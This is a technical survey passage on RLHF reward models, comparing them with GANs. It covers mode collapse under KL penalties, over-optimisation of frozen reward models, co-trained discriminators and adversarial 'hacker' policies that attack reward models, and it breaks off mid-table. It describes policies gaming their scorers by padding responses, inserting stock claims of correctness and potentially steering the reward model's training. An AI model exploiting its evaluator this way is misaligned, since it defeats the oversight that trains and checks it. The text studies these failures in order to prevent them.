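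Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that the two steps together match distributions, producing a policy that visits situations and takes actions about as often as the expert does. A penalty on the cost function determines how the method measures any mismatch, and with no penalty the match is exact. They designed a penalty that makes this measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as in the original GAN, and searching for a cost function then becomes training a discriminator.

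Their algorithm alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy. The discriminator learns to separate the policy's actions from the expert's, giving higher outputs to the policy's actions, which reverses the usual GAN convention. The policy then takes a reinforcement learning step to reduce the logarithm of the discriminator's output. On the harder simulated control tasks, the policy almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance.

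*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) followed a few months later. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) matches expert recordings to real samples, the recovered reward function to the discriminator, and the policy to the generator. It also notes that Ho and Ermon studied only the policy, not the learned reward. This hardly matters in imitation learning, where nobody needs the discriminator once the policy is good. RLHF, however, needs a reward model whose scores stay informative after its training has ended. A perfectly trained GAN discriminator would be useless for this because it gives every sample the same score.

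### The score as a log density ratio

A reward model can be trained on preference pairs that each contain one response from a target source and one from the policy, with the target's response always counted as the better one. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a scoring network this way in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, using responses from the language model GPT-5-Chat as the target and a smaller "student" model as the policy.

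Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out the best possible score. Take two responses, A and B. The target produces them with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and the policy with probabilities $q_A$ and $q_B$. A pair with A from the target and B from the policy has probability $p_A q_B$, and the opposite pair has probability $p_B q_A$. Pairs with the same response on both sides don't depend on the scores. If $d$ is A's score minus B's, the part of the average loss that matters is

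$$p_A q_B \log(1 + e^{-d}) + p_B q_A \log(1 + e^{d})$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(d)$ equals the fraction of mixed pairs in which A came from the target, which gives

$$d = \log\frac{p_A q_B}{p_B q_A} = \log\frac{p_A}{q_A} - \log\frac{p_B}{q_B}$$

With more than two responses, the same condition holds for every pair at once. The optimal score is therefore

$$r^*(y) = \log\frac{p_{\text{target}}(y)}{p_{\text{policy}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

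where the constant may differ between prompts.

In an example from Ma and colleagues, the target produces A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the policy produces A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. When a sample from the target is paired with a different sample from the policy, A comes from the target 94% of the time, so the reward model should score A higher than B by log 16, or about 2.77. An optimal GAN discriminator would give A a score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.2. Before the final sigmoid, those scores are log 4 and −log 4, so the gap is also log 16.

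The proof assumes a scoring network that can represent any function, and a target and policy that both give every response nonzero probability. If the target and the policy share no responses, the optimal gap between them is infinite. In the same situation, a GAN's discriminator becomes perfect and its gradients fail.

### The best policy against a frozen score

Now train the scoring network against the reference policy, freeze it, and let the policy maximise its score with a KL penalty. For any reward, define

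$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substituting it into the policy's objective gives

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{y\sim\pi} r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The policy cannot change $\beta \log Z$, and the last divergence is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the one best policy. With the log density ratio as the reward, it becomes

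$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{target}}(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the example, the reference produces A 20% of the time and the target 80%.

| $\beta$ | Odds of A to B under the best policy | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 |
| 0.1 | about 275 billion to 1 | practically 1 |

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same kind of reward to recover a target mixture of two bell curves exactly, but this works only when $\beta = 1$. With a larger $\beta$ the policy stops short of the target, and with a smaller one it overshoots.

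At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy almost stops producing B, although B makes up a fifth of the target. The score is correct for every response, no opponent changes, and the policy has reached its global optimum. The objective itself specifies this narrow output, so neither a game nor a blind spot is needed to explain it. Because the score describes the reference policy, A still scores 2.77 points higher than B when the policy already produces far too much A. A GAN's discriminator would have lowered A's score by then. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy becomes the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator.

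*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response keeps a nonzero probability if the reference policy gives it one. The probability does stay nonzero, but at $\beta = 0.1$ seeing one B would take about 275 billion samples on average.

### Loss of diversity in language models

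*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to common training settings. Under the best policy, the log-odds of two responses are their log-odds under the reference policy plus their difference in reward divided by $\beta$. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one earns 0.1 more reward, then with $\beta = 0.001$ it becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

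When two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the best policy as under the reference, whatever $\beta$ is. In training on mathematics, every correct answer typically earns 1 point, so an unusual correct solution does not become more likely relative to a common one.

A $\beta$ of 0.001 is realistic, since *ARMOR* (2026) gives this value for DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason. However, the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, and training normally stops well before it reaches the optimum that the formula describes.

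Researchers disagree about the cause. *ARMOR* attributes it to the direction of the KL penalty, which averages over the policy's responses and therefore, it argues, penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference but not responses that the policy has stopped producing. This is slightly overstated, since in the example a policy that produces only A has a divergence of log 5, or 1.61, from dropping B, which made up 80% of the reference. But at $\beta = 0.001$ the resulting penalty is only 0.0016 points of reward, so almost any advantage in score outweighs it.

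GX-Chen and colleagues found that a penalty in the opposite direction, "forward" KL, can also lead to a concentrated optimum. This contradicts the common intuition, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that forward KL makes a model cover all modes. They argue that $\beta$, the rewards and the reference policy matter more than the direction. The direction still makes a large difference in the two-response example. At $\beta = 0.1$, their formula for the forward penalty leaves B with 2.9% of the responses, compared with about 4 in a trillion under the usual penalty. But with equal rewards, neither direction helps the rarer response.

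*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse further back, to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL term only counteracts. This agrees with the limit of small $\beta$.

To test their theory, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of $\beta$, all but one of the standard runs ended with the model giving only one answer. In most, that answer was 1, which had been the more likely output before training.

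The experiment shows collapse clearly, but the formula doesn't fully explain it. Because both answers earn the same reward, the best policy would keep the original ratio of 1s to 2s and could never favour 2. Runs that dropped an answer altogether probably overshot the optimum, and chance may be the reason. Any mixture of 1s and 2s earns the same average reward, so only a weak KL term corrects random shifts between batches, much as a disengaged population drifts through mutation.

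Their remedy raises the reward for good responses that are rare under the reference policy by just enough that all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. With this change, many runs produced 1s and 2s almost equally often.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B, another small language model, on open-ended prompts with a learned reward model and measured diversity. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The last row adds the remedy with a forward KL penalty.

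| Training | Diversity of meaning | Diversity of word sequences | Functionally distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.220 | 0.413 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 0.193 | 0.497 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 0.192 | 0.514 | 3.88 |
| Remedy | 0.193 | 0.568 | 4.62 |

After standard training, the responses varied less in meaning but more in wording. Diversity of meaning fell by about 12%, roughly twice the standard error of that change, and the small drop in the number of distinct responses was well within the error. This effect is much milder than the collapse in the task with 1s and 2s. The remedy increased the number of distinct responses but did not restore the diversity of meaning, so the shape of the optimum may not fully explain the loss.

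A model that loses diversity can also lose the ability to solve some problems. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a frequent pattern in training with automatically checked answers, where accuracy on a single attempt improves but the chance of at least one success in several attempts falls. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. With one attempt per problem, each model solves one problem on average. With ten, the first model almost certainly solves both, while the second still solves only one.

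### Where the likeness fails

Chi and colleagues match the generator to the policy and the discriminator to the reward model. The main difference they name is that ordinary RLHF trains the reward model once and then freezes it, so only the policy keeps adapting. If a policy has a separate adjustable number for each response, a small natural-gradient step (the kind Ho and Ermon used) changes each response's share according to the replicator equation, with the reward as its payoff. These payoffs stay fixed when the reward model is frozen, unlike in rock, paper, scissors, and without a KL penalty the response with the highest reward takes over. Training against a frozen reward model therefore cannot produce the cycling of two opponents that keep adapting to each other, though the policy can still specialise in exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

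The training data differ as well. A discriminator learns from real data, but human preference pairs usually compare two model responses, and the reward model learns the odds that people prefer one to the other. If 70% of people prefer A to B, A's score should exceed B's by log(7/3), or about 0.85, however often the policy produces either. Unlike an up-to-date discriminator's score, a preference score therefore doesn't correct a shortage of Bs. It also doesn't specify how many Bs a good policy should produce, so whether a narrow policy is *too* narrow depends on what its users want, as Cartlidge said of overspecialisation.

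Unlike a GAN's generator, a language model gets no gradient from its scorer, because it samples its words and gradients can't pass through sampling. Chi and colleagues therefore treat the discriminator's score as a reward and use a policy gradient, which makes the sampled responses more or less likely according to their scores. Like an evolving population, the policy has to find a weakness in the reward model by chance before exploiting it, but the policy's own gradient then makes similar responses more likely too.

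An ordinary GAN has no counterpart to the KL penalty, which, when strong, keeps an RLHF policy near the reference model even if the reward model is badly wrong. The generator can move as far from its starting point as the discriminator's scores allow.

### Over-optimising a frozen reward model

The log density ratio made the policy narrow even though every score was correct. Learned reward models also make mistakes, and a policy trained against one for long enough tends to exploit them. Miao and colleagues report that the reward score and response quality typically rise together at first, but later the score keeps rising while quality falls, and the responses become repetitive or overcautious. In 2022, Gao and others examined how this over-optimisation depends on the size of the reward model.

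Wang and colleagues attribute the turning point to the policy's movement into regions that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score no longer tracks quality. Adding a third response, C, to the example shows how abruptly this can happen. C is worthless, and the reference policy produces it once in a million times, but the reward model wrongly scores it at 5. The reward model scores A and B correctly, at 1.39 and −1.39. The best policy produces C in 0.015% of its responses at $\beta = 1$, 0.7% at $\beta = 0.5$, and 90% at $\beta = 0.25$.

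In a recent experiment, Chi and colleagues trained a student model on GPT-5-Chat's responses and froze it. They then trained a discriminator for two epochs to tell the student's responses from GPT-5-Chat's, froze the discriminator, and used it as the reward model for further training of the student. After about 300 training steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), unlike GPT-5-Chat's typical responses. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, they saw no such breakdown in thousands of steps.

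This scorer learned from samples of the target, as a GAN's discriminator does, and not from human preferences. Freezing it was apparently enough to cause the failure, although the two versions also differed somewhat in how their discriminators were trained beforehand. The evidence for the failure is mainly response length, so it doesn't show how quality changed during training.

Not every training run over-optimises its reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues also scored their models with a second reward model that was not used in training. The average score rose from 1.17 before training to 1.32 with GRPO and 1.28 with RLOO. RLOO had a higher training reward than GRPO, but this advantage did not carry over to the second reward model, where the difference between the two is well within the error.

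A KL penalty delays the exploitation of a reward model's mistakes, but it doesn't protect against every kind. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose a worthless response has a probability of $10^{-20}$ under the reference policy and a mistaken score of one million. A policy that produces it once in a thousand times gains 1,000 points of average reward, while the KL divergence rises by only about 0.04. The other 999 responses can stay unchanged, so the average reward rises without any improvement in quality.

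Miao and colleagues instead penalise responses according to how far they lie from ordinary ones in the reward model's internal features, which leaves the policy freer to change its wording. They train the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, and they observe that exploitative responses then lie far from ordinary ones. The result fits the idea that over-optimised policies produce responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, but it relies on GPT-4, another language model, to identify which responses were exploitative.

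## What happens when the reward model is retrained with the policy

A frozen reward model keeps its mistakes throughout training, so a policy that finds one can go on exploiting it. The obvious remedy is to keep training the reward model on the policy's new responses. This makes RLHF more like a GAN, because both networks adapt to each other, and it may cause the same failures. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover most of these failures, though usually one at a time and in different systems.

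### Exploitation

In the distillation experiment of Chi and colleagues, the student's responses became far too long after about 300 steps of training against a frozen discriminator, but not when the discriminator was trained along with the student.

1. During a warm-up pass through 200,000 prompts, the student learns to imitate GPT-5-Chat's responses by ordinary fine-tuning. Meanwhile, the discriminator learns to score GPT-5-Chat's responses above the student's.
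2. The student then writes eight responses to each prompt, and the discriminator scores them.
3. The reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO makes responses that score above their group's average more likely, and the others less likely.
4. The discriminator trains on pairs that each contain GPT-5-Chat's response and one of the student's eight.
5. Steps 2 to 4 continue for two more passes through the prompts.

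The run has about 2,400 steps. The warm-up takes a third of them, which leaves roughly 1,600 steps of stable adversarial training, about five times as long as the student lasted against the frozen discriminator.

The students' responses did get longer. On test prompts from the same source as the training prompts, responses from their teacher, GPT-5-Chat, average 329 tokens. The five students averaged between 322 and 345 tokens before training and between 372 and 439 after it, so all of them moved away from the teacher's length. These figures may understate the drift, because Chi and colleagues chose which saved version of each student to evaluate partly by whether its responses were an acceptable length. Some of the extra length may be useful, since in nearly all comparisons human raters preferred the co-trained students' responses to those of the original and fine-tuned models more than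 half the time.

A toy experiment suggests that co-training can still lose modes. The teacher chose among the digits 0 to 9 from a distribution with several peaks, while the student could represent only a single bell curve. Fine-tuning spread the student over all the digits, but adversarial training concentrated it on the peaks it could fit. Chi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a small student may do better by imitating part of its teacher's behaviour well. This is still mode collapse, though the student's limited capacity is enough to explain it. They did not measure whether their language models also lost some kinds of response.

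The two networks also had to stay in balance, as in a GAN. On an automatic score where 50 means parity with GPT-4o's reference answers, skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered one student's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from plain fine-tuning. For a smaller student, using a discriminator more than twice its size lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8, and replacing the paired loss with the standard GAN loss lowered it to 47.9.

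A co-trained discriminator can also protect another reward from exploitation. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to accompany a melody with chords in real time, without knowing the notes to come. Learned reward models scored how well the chords fitted the melody. A policy trained on this reward exploited it by repeating a few simple chords, and a KL penalty was not enough to stop it.

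Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learns to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in a dataset. If it gives a sequence the probability $D$ of being real, the policy receives an extra reward of $-\log(1-D)$. The discriminator receives only the chords, so realistic chords that ignore the melody could fool it, but they would earn a low coherence reward. Repetitive chords fit the melody, but the discriminator can easily recognise them as generated.

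The extra reward is the original GAN loss with its sign reversed, and it has the same weakness. Two sequences with scores of 0.001 and 0.002 differ in reward by only about 0.001, so the coherence reward easily outweighs the discriminator's reward when the chords are least realistic. Wu and colleagues therefore update the discriminator only once for every five policy updates during the first 200 steps, and then only when the average extra reward over the last three policy updates exceeds 1, which corresponds to a score of about 0.63.

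They tested the policy on fixed melodies, with a second model that played the melody, and in live sessions with 12 expert musicians. They report that adding the discriminator to reinforcement learning made the accompaniment more varied and coherent, and that the policy adapted faster. The musicians also felt more in control. An exploitable reward can therefore remain useful if a second scorer keeps learning to recognise the exploits. This scorer needs examples of good output, such as the human-written responses that RLHF uses for fine-tuning.

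### Forgetting

Chi and colleagues train their discriminator only on the student's current responses, so it could forget earlier ones, as GAN discriminators do. In a hypothetical example from Ma and colleagues, a student first invents facts, then switches to unhelpful refusals. The invented facts disappear from the discriminator's training data, although the student could start inventing facts again.

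Their remedy is replay, which means training again on stored examples. They store the 4,096 most recent comparisons, each with a prompt, GPT-5-Chat's response and one of the student's. Once the store has enough comparisons, half of each discriminator batch comes from it. The batch size stays the same, and the student still learns only from new responses.

Replay changes the score that the discriminator learns, because the optimal score is the log density ratio between the target and the responses that the discriminator trains against, which now include old ones. In the earlier example, where the target produces 80% A and the student 20%, A should score 2.77 points higher than B without replay. If half of the stored responses are A, an equal mix of stored and new responses contains 35% A, and the gap shrinks to 2.01. A passing change in the student therefore affects the score less.

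The same inertia can make the student overshoot. Suppose it has just reached the target's 80% A, but the store, filled earlier, is still only 20% A. The mixture is then half A, so A still scores 1.39 points higher than B, although the two should now score the same. Similarly, mixing current and previous fakes did not stop the outward spiral in the $xy$ game. Ma and colleagues prove that replay makes the scores more accurate if it reduces their random error by more than the bias it adds, but they assume this condition without showing that it holds in practice.

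They trained two students, with three random seeds each, and had three other language models judge the responses. The table gives averages over four sets of prompts, again on a scale where 50 means as good as a reference answer.

| Student | Judge | Fine-tuning only | Co-trained discriminator | Co-trained with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
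| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Replay improved the average by 1.0 to 2.0 points. One point is a small difference. If the judge gives the reference 7 out of 10, a student needs a rating of about 7.3 to score 51. Replay came out ahead for every student, judge and set of prompts, but these 24 comparisons share prompts and reference answers, so they are far from independent. No people judged the responses.

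The first two rows also raise doubts about co-training itself. Without replay, the co-trained discriminator improved on fine-tuning by only 0.5 and 0.1 points, while the same student's responses improved by 1.9 points when scored by the third judge.

The evidence that forgetting was the problem comes from a single run of 748 updates. Before each update, Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator scored GPT-5-Chat's response above the student's new one. This accuracy fell below 50% six times without replay and once with it. These drops could occur when a student returns to responses that the discriminator has forgotten, but they were rare with or without replay. Average accuracy hardly differed, at 89.4% without replay and 90.3% with it.

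The store holds only the last 16 steps of training, about 2% of the run, which makes forgetting a less likely explanation. If the student gave up a kind of response 20 steps ago, the store no longer contains examples of it. Replay over such a short period probably helps mainly by smoothing the discriminator's changes. The elastic weight consolidation experiments on GANs had the same ambiguity. Comparing a store that covers the whole run with a discriminator that learns more slowly would help to separate the effect of memory from that of smoothing.

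### Lost signal

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the responses to it earn the same reward. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often this happens when part of the reward is retrained.

The rewards come from rubrics, lists of weighted criteria written for each prompt. For a problem about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, one criterion might be that the response gives an area of 144. One language model, Qwen3-8B, alternates between answering prompts and writing rubrics, and a smaller frozen model scores each answer against the rubric. Training the rubric writer therefore changes the reward, even though the scoring model stays the same.

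Chen and colleagues first used an existing method, EvoLM, which switches between policy and rubric training every 50 steps. They checked 100 fixed prompts at five points during training. The share of prompts on which all answers earned identical rewards stayed between 27% and 32% through step 800, then reached 44% at step 1,000. With 100 prompts, each figure has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points, so the earlier changes are probably noise. The final increase is larger than one would expect from noise, but it was measured at only one checkpoint.

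Answers can receive equal scores because they are nearly the same or because the rubric fails to capture their differences. A fixed schedule treats both cases alike. RACE, the remedy proposed by Chen and colleagues, distinguishes between them.

1. If a group's scores differ clearly, the policy trains on it.
2. If the scores are nearly equal, RACE checks the variety of the answers by counting distinct three-word sequences and comparing numerical summaries of their meaning. It ignores the group if the answers are too similar.
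3. If the answers differ but their scores do not, RACE blames the rubric. It stores the prompt with the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers.
4. When too many groups have uniformly high scores, at first about 40%, RACE pauses policy training and trains the rubric writer on the stored pairs. A new rubric earns a reward for separating the two answers in the same direction as the old one.
5. When the rubric writer's reward stops improving, policy training resumes.

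The thresholds adjust during training. After 500 policy updates, 22.4% of groups had identical rewards under RACE, compared with 44% under EvoLM. RACE had used 200 rubric updates by then, and EvoLM had used 500. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because RACE's comes from groups in its own training and EvoLM's from the 100 fixed prompts, but RACE's share showed no upward trend.

Even with RACE, 24.5% of groups over the whole run had identical rewards, and the average spread of scores within a group shrank from 0.073 to 0.064. In 95.5% of the tied groups, every answer scored at least 0.8. The policy had become good enough to satisfy all the criteria, just as Hillis's sorting networks came to pass almost all their tests. A GAN's generator usually loses its signal in the opposite way, when the discriminator rejects all of its fakes. Coevolution researchers would call both cases disengagement.

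On eight benchmarks, RACE averaged 73.0 and EvoLM 71.3. The timing of the switches seems to account for much of the difference, since RACE's average fell to 71.3 with fixed 50-step phases. The comparison with EvoLM is less certain, because Chen and colleagues ran RACE three times but took the other methods' results from earlier publications.

RACE's rubric training also has a weakness, because the old rubric's scores determine which stored answer counts as better, with no outside label as a check. If the old rubric scored the worse answer higher, the new rubric is rewarded for doing the same. As printed, the reward also reaches its maximum once the new rubric separates the answers as widely as the old one did (or by 0.05, if the old gap was smaller). It therefore mostly preserves old distinctions and does little to sharpen them.

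The rubrics did improve on an outside benchmark, RewardBench2, which tests whether a scorer rates known better answers higher. RACE's rubrics scored 49.2 and EvoLM's 46.0. But a conventional reward model scored 86.4 on this benchmark and produced the weakest policy, which averaged 63.5. Accuracy on a fixed test is evidently a poor guide to how well a scorer will train a changing policy.

### Self-reinforcing error

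In iterative RLHF, developers collect new preference labels on the policy's current responses, retrain the reward model on them, then continue training the policy. The policy therefore influences what the reward model learns. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that ignoring this influence can lead to "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting data reinforces them.

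Write $\theta$ for the policy's weights, $\phi^*$ for the reward model's weights after retraining, and $J$ for the policy's objective, which is its average reward minus the KL penalty. The full gradient is

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}J}{\mathrm{d}\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi^*}\,\frac{\mathrm{d}\phi^*}{\mathrm{d}\theta}$$

Standard training uses only $\partial J/\partial\theta$, which treats the reward model as fixed. It omits the steering term, a product that measures how a change in the policy would alter the policy's future rewards by changing the reward model's training data.

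The formula has the same form as the gradient in unrolled GANs, where the extra product describes the discriminator's reaction. In a GAN, this product vanishes at the discriminator's optimum because the discriminator and generator share an objective. A reward model minimises its errors in predicting preferences, which is a different objective from the policy's. Changing its weights can therefore still raise the policy's reward after retraining has converged, so the corresponding product, the steering term, remains however thoroughly the reward model is retrained.

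For a single response $y$, the steering term measures how much the policy's average reward would change if retraining gave that response slightly more weight. An accurate label on an overrated response lowers its score and usually the scores of similar responses, so the term tends to be negative. Gauthier and colleagues simplify it by considering only the effect of a response on its own score. If the reward model learns by minimising squared error, the simplified correction is

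$$-\bigl(r(y) - U(y)\bigr)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r(y) \rVert^2$$

where $r(y)$ is the score, $U(y)$ the response's true value, and the last factor the squared length of the score's gradient with respect to the reward model's weights.

Suppose one response scores 8 but deserves 5, and another scores 6 but deserves 7. If the last factor is 1 for both, the corrections are −3 and +1. Training then favors the second response, whereas standard training would favor the first.

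Retraining can reinforce a reward model's error, although accurate labels on overrated responses often correct it. In small simulations, Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was most likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true values, and that a larger reward model could greatly improve standard training. For example, a reward model that registers only length cannot distinguish useful detail from padding. When the policy starts padding its responses, retraining lowers the scores of all long responses, including the detailed ones. The error changes, but the reward model still cannot score detail above padding. As with a discriminator of limited size, more data will not remove this blind spot.

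Looking ahead could also encourage the policy to manipulate the reward model. The exact steering term favours any response that raises the policy's future rewards, even if it does so by making the reward model overrate other responses. Gauthier and colleagues describe a policy that follows the full gradient as naturally self-correcting. That is clear for the simplified correction, which always counts against an overrated response, but not for the exact term. Their theory also assumes that the reward model's loss has a single lowest point, which is generally untrue of large neural networks.

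They tested the correction on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight candidate responses to a prompt and was trained on the one with the highest score. A frozen Llama-3.2-1B supplied the preference labels for retraining in place of human raters. To save computation, they retrained only the reward model's final scoring layer, which limited what it could learn.

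One version of the correction used the frozen model's preferences to calculate how much the reward model overrated a candidate. A second, more practical version estimated this from how the reward model's own preferences had changed in its latest update. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

| Correction, compared with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
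|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the frozen model's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Uses changes in the reward model | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first result is much stronger, but the comparison is unfair because the correction is calculated from the true preferences. This gives the policy information that it gets only indirectly, through the reward model, in standard training. In the example with scores of 8 and 6, the corrected scores are 5 and 7, exactly the true values. Part of the improvement may come from information about the true preferences and not from foresight.

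The second correction avoids this problem, but the evidence for it is weak. Nearly half of the comparisons were ties. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Both tests account for variation between questions but not between training runs. The comparison also covers only the final policies, so it does not show whether standard training collapsed or merely improved less.

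### Mutual accommodation

A policy and its evaluator might also settle on the same shortcut. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the two adapt to each other, they often stabilise shared blind spots instead of removing them. In this mutual accommodation, the evaluator's changes help preserve the flaw, whereas ordinary exploitation requires only that the policy adapt to it. The idea is part of Wang and colleagues' hypothesis about reward hacking, and direct evidence for it is hard to find.

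Rentschler and Roberts (2026) describe the closest case in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on grade-school mathematics without showing it the correct answers. After each solution, they asked the same model, with its current weights, "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in training with the correct answers.

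When training continued for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with stock claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts think the policy was exploiting the evaluator's tendency to agree.

They then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators, the policy itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the policy found stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. Adding evaluators does not help much if they all make the same mistake. The classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues fooled with evolved images also made some of the same mistakes as each other.

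However, the experiment doesn't establish mutual accommodation. The evaluator changes only because it shares its weights with the policy, and nothing trains it to judge better or worse. Accuracy also peaked and then began to fall with two frozen evaluators, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, which could not have accommodated the policy. The whole result may come from the policy exploiting a weakness the evaluator already had. A better test would be to save evaluators from different points in training and check whether the policy's stock phrases fool the later ones more easily.

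A small amount of outside information made a large difference. For a fraction of the training problems, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt when it judged solutions. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the prompts included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did. The evaluator did not train on these answers.

A short calculation suggests why so few answers could be enough. Suppose stock phrases lead the evaluator to give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 whether the answer is right or wrong. Correct answers then earn no extra reward on ordinary prompts. When the evaluator is given the correct answer, it might give "Yes" a probability of only 0.001 for a wrong one, which lowers the policy's reward by 6.9 points. If this happens on 1% of prompts, correct answers have an average advantage of only 0.07 points, but nothing else in the reward distinguishes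 right from wrong. The training method also doesn't scale down large reward differences within a group, so these few prompts have a strong influence.

The systems that retrain their scorers differ in how much outside information they receive.

| System | Part that changes with the policy | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from GPT-5-Chat | Discriminator | A response from GPT-5-Chat in every comparison |
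| Music accompaniment | Discriminator | Chord sequences from a dataset |
| Iterative RLHF with Llama-3.2-1B | Reward model's scoring layer | Preference labels from a frozen model |
| RACE | Rubric writer | Scores from a frozen judge, without correct answers |
| Self-evaluation in mathematics | Evaluator, which shares the policy's weights | None, or the correct answer in 1% or 10% of prompts |

The sharp fall in accuracy occurred in the system whose evaluator initially had no outside information. The systems differ in too many other ways to attribute the fall to this lack alone, but the experiment with correct answers supports that explanation because it changed only the outside information. Real data may similarly keep a GAN's discriminator and generator from adapting only to each other.

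Outside information corrects only the errors it exposes. The correct result of an arithmetic problem exposes a wrong answer but not a bad explanation, so a policy could still add empty stock phrases to correct answers. Open-ended writing often has no single correct answer to give the evaluator, so choosing what to check is harder than in mathematics.

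## Policies trained to attack the reward model

Co-training can correct a reward model for an exploit only after the policy in training has found it. Developers can instead train a separate adversarial policy to write responses that the reward model scores too highly, then use those responses to repair the reward model before the main policy trains. Like Hillis's parasites, the adversarial policy succeeds by exposing flaws. Wang and colleagues recommend training such "hacker models" because checking for a fixed list of known exploits misses new ones.

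Experience with GANs and coevolution suggests that training a policy to attack a reward model, then repairing the model, can fail in several ways. The attacker may settle on a few exploits, and the repaired model may become vulnerable to old ones again or resist only the kind of attack it was trained on. Success against the current opponent may also be a poor measure of true quality.

### Finding errors and retraining on them

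Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, developed a method called Adv-RM. It attacks one reward model, the target, and uses a second reward model to indicate where the target is wrong. One round works like this:

1. Start the adversarial policy as a copy of an ordinary language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, set a threshold equal to the target's average score for that model's responses.
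2. Train the adversarial policy by reinforcement learning. A response above the threshold earns the target's score minus $\lambda$ times the second model's score, with $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. A response below the threshold always earns less than one above it.
3. Collect responses from the whole training run. Keep those above the threshold for which the weighted difference between the two scores is unusually large, which suggests that they lie outside the target's training distribution.
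4. Pair each of these with an ordinary response that the target scores above average, and label the ordinary response as better.
5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.

The threshold and the large $\lambda$ are both essential, as an example shows. Suppose the threshold is 0 and $\lambda$ is 10.

| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | Difference with equal weights | Difference with $\lambda = 10$ |
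|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, but the target overrates it | 6 | 2 | 4 | −14 |
| Bad, and fools the target | 1.5 | −2 | 3.5 | 21.5 |
| Bad, and fools neither | −3 | −5 | 2 | 47 |

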